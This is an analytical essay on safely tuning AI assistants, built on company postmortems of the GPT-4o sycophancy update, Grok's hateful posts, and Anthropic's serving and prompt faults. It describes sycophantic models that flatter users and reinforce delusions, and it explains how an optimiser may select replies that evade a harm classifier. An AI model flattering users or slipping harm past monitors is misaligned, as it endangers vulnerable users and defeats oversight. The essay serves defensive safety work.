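A guardrail certificate covers one behaviour that somebody has defined and labelled. An assistant such as ChatGPT can go wrong in many other ways, and its developers often change its model, prompt and settings. Several companies have published accounts of changes that went badly. They do not mention Bayesian optimisation, but each change was in effect a trial on live users, so the accounts show which limits a safe search would have needed.

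### What companies measured before each change

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update was a newly trained model, not just a new setting. Its training combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and down ratings.

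OpenAI had tested the update on tasks such as maths and coding, checked it mainly for harm by malicious users, and run a small A/B test that recorded ratings and usage. The results were generally good, so OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. A limit on how often the model endorses a false belief or a harmful plan could have caught the fault.

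A safe optimiser would not have helped without that measurement. A flattering assistant can score well on user approval, just as the quadrotor scored well before it crashed, so an optimiser with that objective might even have searched for more flattering configurations.

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, failed in a different way in July 2025. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed an update to other code that had brought back a set of deprecated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours.

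xAI's full statement, reposted on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, describes testing each new model on its own, then testing the whole bot with its prompt against the kinds of people found on X. xAI does not say there whether this code update went through those tests, and it gives no numerical limit on hateful replies. Such a limit would have caught the fault only if xAI had measured the bot as it was running, with the old instructions added. Five months earlier, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) had left even the thresholds for malicious use, such as help with weapons, to a future version.

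The old instructions may be only part of the explanation. Czopek notes that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days before, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that serves its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs and got worse answers. A routine change to load balancing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety tests and a first release to small "canary" groups, didn't reveal the problem.

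An average can hide a fault like this. Suppose that 10% of answers normally fail and that misrouting raises this to 30%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 percentage points. The failure rate measured on a canary group of 10,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the rise would look like chance. With 16% misrouted, the rise is 3.2 points, which is easy to detect.

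A separate limit for each type of server would have caught the fault earlier. Anthropic already required answers to be equally good on every hardware platform, but its tests were too noisy to enforce this. It has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the live system.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems the company had in 2026 with settings in its programming assistant that an optimiser might well tune. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, lower effort had given slightly worse answers with much shorter delays for most tasks. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The company had measured the right quantities but misjudged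 how much quality users would give up for speed.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that asked for final answers of at most 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. One test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. A limit on coding quality would have worked only if the original tests had included that one.

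Companies sometimes release an update that scores worse than the version it replaces. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI updated the model in the free version of ChatGPT on 29 October 2026 to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI reported the same day that the new model made more factual errors, on all six measures, than the version released three weeks earlier. Its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on HealthBench, a set of health questions, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder set.

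A limit of "no worse than the current version" would have blocked this update. A limit of "no worse than the August model" on factual errors would have let it through, because the update still made fewer errors than that model. The result of a safety test can therefore depend on which version the company chooses as its baseline.

### Turning a behaviour into a limit

Before an optimiser can use a rule such as "the assistant must not be sycophantic", the operator has to decide which conversations count, who judges them, over what period, and how many failures are acceptable. For example, the constraint might be that in at most 1% of conversations where a user plans to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the assistant endorses the plan without suggesting medical advice, as judged by two clinicians. This is much narrower than sycophancy in general, but people can measure it.

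It also matters whether a harm limit applies per request or per user. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one bad answer. At Anthropic, follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so the faults fell more heavily on some users. Under a per-request limit, one bad answer each for 50 people counts the same as 50 bad answers for one person.

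Adding limits increases coverage but also causes more false alarms. If a good configuration has a 2.3% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests by bad luck, it has a 37% chance of failing at least one. The operator can reduce this by making each test larger, which costs more, or by allowing a wider margin, which lets more real faults through.

Some useful judgements can't be expressed as numbers. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. A Gaussian process cannot easily model a tester's feeling that something is off, but testers can still veto a configuration before it is tried.

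### The cost of measuring a rare harm

The next calculation is an illustration, not a result from any real service. Suppose that at most 0.1% of replies may be harmful and that a configuration's true rate is 0.05%, half the limit. A trial with $n$ requests measures a rate $r$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 requests, about five replies are harmful and the standard error is about 0.022 percentage points. If the measured rate equals the true rate, adding three standard errors gives about 0.117%, which is above the limit, so the trial can't show by itself that the configuration is safe. With 40,000 requests, the standard error falls to about 0.011 percentage points and the upper bound to about 0.084%, which is low enough for the trial to show that the configuration is safe.

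Even with 40,000 requests, a good configuration sometimes fails the trial. A configuration passes if it gives at most 25 harmful replies. With a true rate of 0.05%, it passes 89% of the time, while a configuration exactly at the limit passes less than 1% of the time.

Twenty trials of this size take 800,000 requests. If every configuration has a true rate of 0.05%, about 400 people get harmful replies (assuming one request each), even though every trial meets the safety constraint. If the old configuration also has a rate of 0.05%, about 400 harmful replies would have occurred without any tuning. If its rate is 0.02%, the search adds about 240. If every configuration tried were at the limit, the total would be about 800.

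A hard limit on the rate of a harmful event must hold in every trial, but the event can still occur in any of them. This is acceptable when the event is a mildly rude answer. When it is a reply with instructions that could help someone kill people, even one may be too many, so the operator needs a rule or filter that acts before the reply reaches the user. No filter is perfect, but the operator can test it without exposing anyone to harmful replies.

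Somebody also has to recognise the harmful replies. At 30 seconds each, reading 800,000 replies takes about 6,700 hours. The current configuration needs the same check before the search can start.

### Sharing results between configurations

A GP can reduce the amount of testing needed by using each trial to learn about similar configurations. Suppose that before any trial it predicts a harmful-reply rate of 0.05% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. The operator tries four similar configurations with 10,000 requests each and measures a rate of 0.05% for all four. The table gives the upper bound, at three standard deviations, for different assumptions about how strongly the configurations' rates are correlated.

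| Data and assumption | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| One trial, nothing shared | 0.111% |
| Four trials, correlation of 0.5 between any two configurations | 0.109% |
| Four trials, correlation of 0.95 | 0.092% |
| A fifth configuration with no trial, correlation of 0.95 with each of the four | 0.099% |

The GP certifies all four configurations with 40,000 requests in total, instead of 40,000 each, when the correlation is 0.95. When the correlation is 0.5, it certifies none of them from the same measurements, so the reduction in requests comes entirely from the smoothness assumption.

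The last row is the most worrying because, under the stronger assumption, the GP certifies a configuration that has not answered any requests. This may be reasonable if the fifth configuration differs only by a slightly higher temperature, but there is little reason to believe the correlation if its system prompt has a new sentence.

Data from other services could help to choose the length-scale, but suitable data may be hard to find. In a study of public code, Zine and colleagues found that 57% to 62% of the combinations of inference options appeared in only one repository, even when they ignored the options' values.

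### When a classifier estimates the harm

Because people can't read every reply, an operator would probably use a classifier to count the harmful ones. If the classifier catches a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the rate it reports is

$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose $s$ is 80% and $f$ is 0.1%. A configuration with a true rate of 0.05% then has a reported rate of 0.14%, which is above the 0.1% limit, even though most of the flagged replies are harmless. The operator could correct for this if $s$ and $f$ stayed the same.

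But a new configuration can change how the assistant writes, which can change how well the classifier works. If a new prompt doubles the true rate to 0.1% but makes the harmful replies so polite that the classifier catches only 40% of them, the reported rate is still 0.14%. Sampling more requests does not solve this, because it reduces the random error but not the bias. A search that keeps choosing configurations with low reported rates may even favour those whose harmful replies the classifier misses.

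Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, study safe search when part of the constraint is never observed. Their example is a drug trial in which a new treatment must not be much worse than the standard one. Doctors see how a patient does on the new drug, but never how the same patient would have done on the standard one. The method replaces the missing outcome with a cautious estimate:

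1. Collect past cases with known outcomes and split them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model on the first set to predict the outcome $Y$ under the standard treatment.
3. On the calibration set, calculate how far each real outcome lies above its prediction.
4. Add a high percentile of these errors to the new prediction. The result, $\hat U$, is at least as high as the unseen outcome with probability $1-\epsilon$.
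5. Count the trial as safe only if

$$Y(x_t) - \hat U_t + \omega \ge 0$$

where $Y(x_t)$ is the outcome under the new treatment and $\omega$ is the amount by which it may be worse.

The search then uses the online conformal method of Zhang, Park and Simeone, which becomes more cautious after violations and limits their share to $\alpha$. Since the estimate can also be wrong, Avery and colleagues lower the target to

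$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}$$

If at most 5% of trials may break the limit and $\epsilon$ is 1%, the search's target must be about 4%. With four estimated quantities, each with a 1% risk of error, the target falls to about 1%.

The tests used a chemical-reaction simulator, film ratings and artificial functions, with $\alpha$ set to 10%. The method kept violations below this rate in the main tests, and many of the recorded violations were false alarms caused by its caution. When predictions were poor or data noisy, violations still stayed below 10%, but the method went back to the standard choice more often. The guarantee failed when the people or conditions in the search differed from those in the calibration data and the method didn't correct for this.

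Avery and colleagues argue that the approach extends to any constraint with an estimated quantity, though they did not study harm classifiers. To apply it to a configuration's harm rate, the operator would need past configurations for which both the classifier and human reviewers had measured the rate. A bound with a 1% risk of error needs at least 99 such configurations. If reviewers read 40,000 replies for each, they would read almost four million in total. With nine past configurations, the smallest possible risk of error is 10%, so the operator would have to tolerate violations in more than 10% of trials.

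The classifier would also have to make similar errors on the new configurations and the old ones. Avery and colleagues correct for changes in observable inputs, such as patients' age, by giving more weight to similar calibration cases. They offer no correction for a classifier that gets worse at recognising harm because the replies have changed. They also warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk applications.

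An assistant's operator doesn't need this method for some comparisons. A drug trial can't give one patient both treatments at once, but an operator can run the current configuration on another random group of users at the same time and measure its average directly. The classifier still makes errors, so people have to read a random sample of replies from both groups, including replies it didn't flag.

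### Small changes to a prompt

A few words can greatly change an assistant's behaviour. xAI's deprecated instructions contained 11 items, and its engineers traced the hateful replies to three of them by removing lines and retesting. Of the three, quoted in Willison (2025), one told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human. Each instruction looks much less dangerous alone than in a thread full of hate speech.

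Anthropic now plans to test the effect of each line in Claude Code's system prompt in the same way. For an 11-line prompt, removing one line at a time takes 11 tests, plus one of the full prompt. But this can miss the effects of combinations. Anthropic's length limit, for example, reduced coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing every combination of 11 lines would take 2,048 tests.

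This makes the assumptions of a safe search over prompts hard to justify. LoSBO needs a maximum rate of change, but nobody knows how far the rate of harmful replies can rise when one sentence changes. A GP needs a length-scale, but a numerical description of prompts, such as the ratings used by Lin and colleagues, could place a harmless prompt right next to a dangerous one. An operator can avoid much of this problem by treating each prompt as a separate system, testing it in full, and using the GP to share results only between numerical settings under the same prompt.

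Even numerical settings can have sudden effects. One of Anthropic's 2025 faults came from a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely next word, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same request could work once and fail the next time. A GP fitted to good results at batch sizes on either side of an affected one would have predicted a good result there too.

### Harms that take weeks to appear

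OpenAI admitted in its first account of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed over a million words of a man's conversations with ChatGPT, which had reinforced his delusions for nearly a month. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so a classifier may be able to detect this kind of harm as it develops. A test that rates single replies could still miss how the harm builds up.

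Long conversations have become a central concern. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026 that linked extended ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, without establishing that the chatbot caused them. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and reports that its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, if responses failed independently, about 40% of conversations with 50 responses would contain at least one failure.

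Delayed harm also makes a safe search very slow. If a harm takes four weeks to appear, 30 trials run one after another take more than two years. Shorter trials have the same weakness as Facebook's short tests, because a configuration can pass before its delayed effects appear.

A trial may also affect the next one. Someone who has spent a week with a flattering assistant may write differently to its replacement, and the assistant may remember earlier conversations. The usual GP model assumes that a result depends only on the configuration being tried, so it also leaves out the effect of switching. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. For these users, a search that changed the personality 30 times could do harm even if each version were harmless alone.

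### New models and old trials

A new model can make earlier trials misleading, even when every setting stays the same. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. GPT-6 Luna went live in the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, and OpenAI replaced it with an updated version 22 days later. A search running one trial a day would have had 22 trials before the model changed.

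The operator can treat the model version as a context, as König and colleagues did with the load on a motor. In the running example, a trial at $x = 0.5$ returned a safety margin of 1.0. If the kernel value between the old and new versions is 0.9, the GP predicts a margin of 0.89 for the same configuration on the new model, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the lower bound at $\beta = 2$ is just above 0. With a kernel value of 0.8, the lower bound is −0.42, and the configuration is no longer in the safe set.

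Nobody knows the right kernel value before testing the new model, so it's safer to start again with the current settings and an empty record. These settings need a new offline test before they can count as the initial safe set. Engineers can still use old trials to choose which configurations to test first, since a bad choice only wastes time.

### A staged procedure

MLOps Community, a site for people who run machine-learning systems, recommends treating prompts with the same care as models, by keeping a record of every version, testing it and releasing it in stages. A procedure for tuning an assistant could have five stages:

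1. **Fixed rules.** Reject configurations that break a rule one can check without a trial.
2. **Offline tests.** Run the rest on labelled examples of each behaviour that has a limit.
3. **Replayed or shadow traffic.** Let them answer recorded requests, or copies of live requests, without showing the replies to users.
4. **A small live share.** Give the best configuration to a small random group of users, next to a control group with the current one.
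5. **Automatic rollback.** Return everyone to the old configuration if a measurement crosses its limit.

The rules have to apply to what the system runs. xAI's prompt changed because other code added text to it, so the check should compare the fully assembled prompt with the approved version each time the software changes. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) provides for a full risk assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year and smaller evaluations at certain trigger points. A yearly assessment would be far too slow to catch a fault that lasts 16 hours.

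Offline tests are the right place for certificates based on calibration data, but they only cover behaviours that somebody thought to include. Tests that open a fresh conversation each time miss faults that depend on the conversation's history. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

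Shadow traffic solves much of the rare-harm problem. The 800,000 requests in the illustration would still produce about 400 harmful replies, but no user would see them. Ordinary constrained optimisation would then be enough, as it is on a test copy of a server. Shadow traffic does require computing time and labelling, and letting reviewers read users' messages creates a privacy risk.

However, shadow traffic is realistic only for the next reply, because the user's second message depends on the assistant's first answer. If the new configuration answers differently, the recorded second message may no longer fit. The operator can simulate the user with another language model, but the result then depends on how well that model imitates people who are lonely, angry or deluded. If the assistant sends emails or edits files, the operator also has to simulate these actions.

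Trying the new configuration on a small share of live traffic is therefore still necessary, but it is a weak test for rare harms. If a service gets a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new configuration, collecting 40,000 requests takes four days. Checking a limit on delayed harm takes longer. Anthropic has promised "soak periods" for any change to Claude Code that might make the model less intelligent, so that the change runs for a while before a wider release.

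Automatic rollback can only respond after something has gone wrong. Suppose an alarm goes off when 20 of the latest 10,000 replies are harmful. If the harm rate is at the limit of 0.1%, a given set of 10,000 replies has about a 0.3% chance of causing a false alarm. If a fault raises the rate to 1%, the alarm goes off after about 2,000 requests, when 20 people have already received a harmful reply. If the rate rises only to 0.2%, the alarm may take 10,000 requests or more to go off.

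These numbers apply only if labels are instant and correct. OpenAI watched early usage for two days before it was clear that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then took around 24 hours to restore the old model. This suggests that settings and prompts are much quicker to reverse than models, which is a good reason to roll them out separately. A rollback also works only if the old configuration is still compatible with everything else that has changed, much as GoSafe needed a backup controller that could recover from the robot's current state.

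Safe Bayesian optimisation could have a limited role in the fourth stage, adjusting a few numerical settings while the model and prompt stay fixed. The safety limits would apply to quantities that the operator can measure quickly and often, such as delays or the share of conversations in which the assistant refuses to answer. The experiments with drones, cars and accelerators are weak evidence for this use, because their trials gave safety readings within seconds or minutes. The SCOOT and SLO-Guard searches tuned language-model servers, but on test machines with no users.
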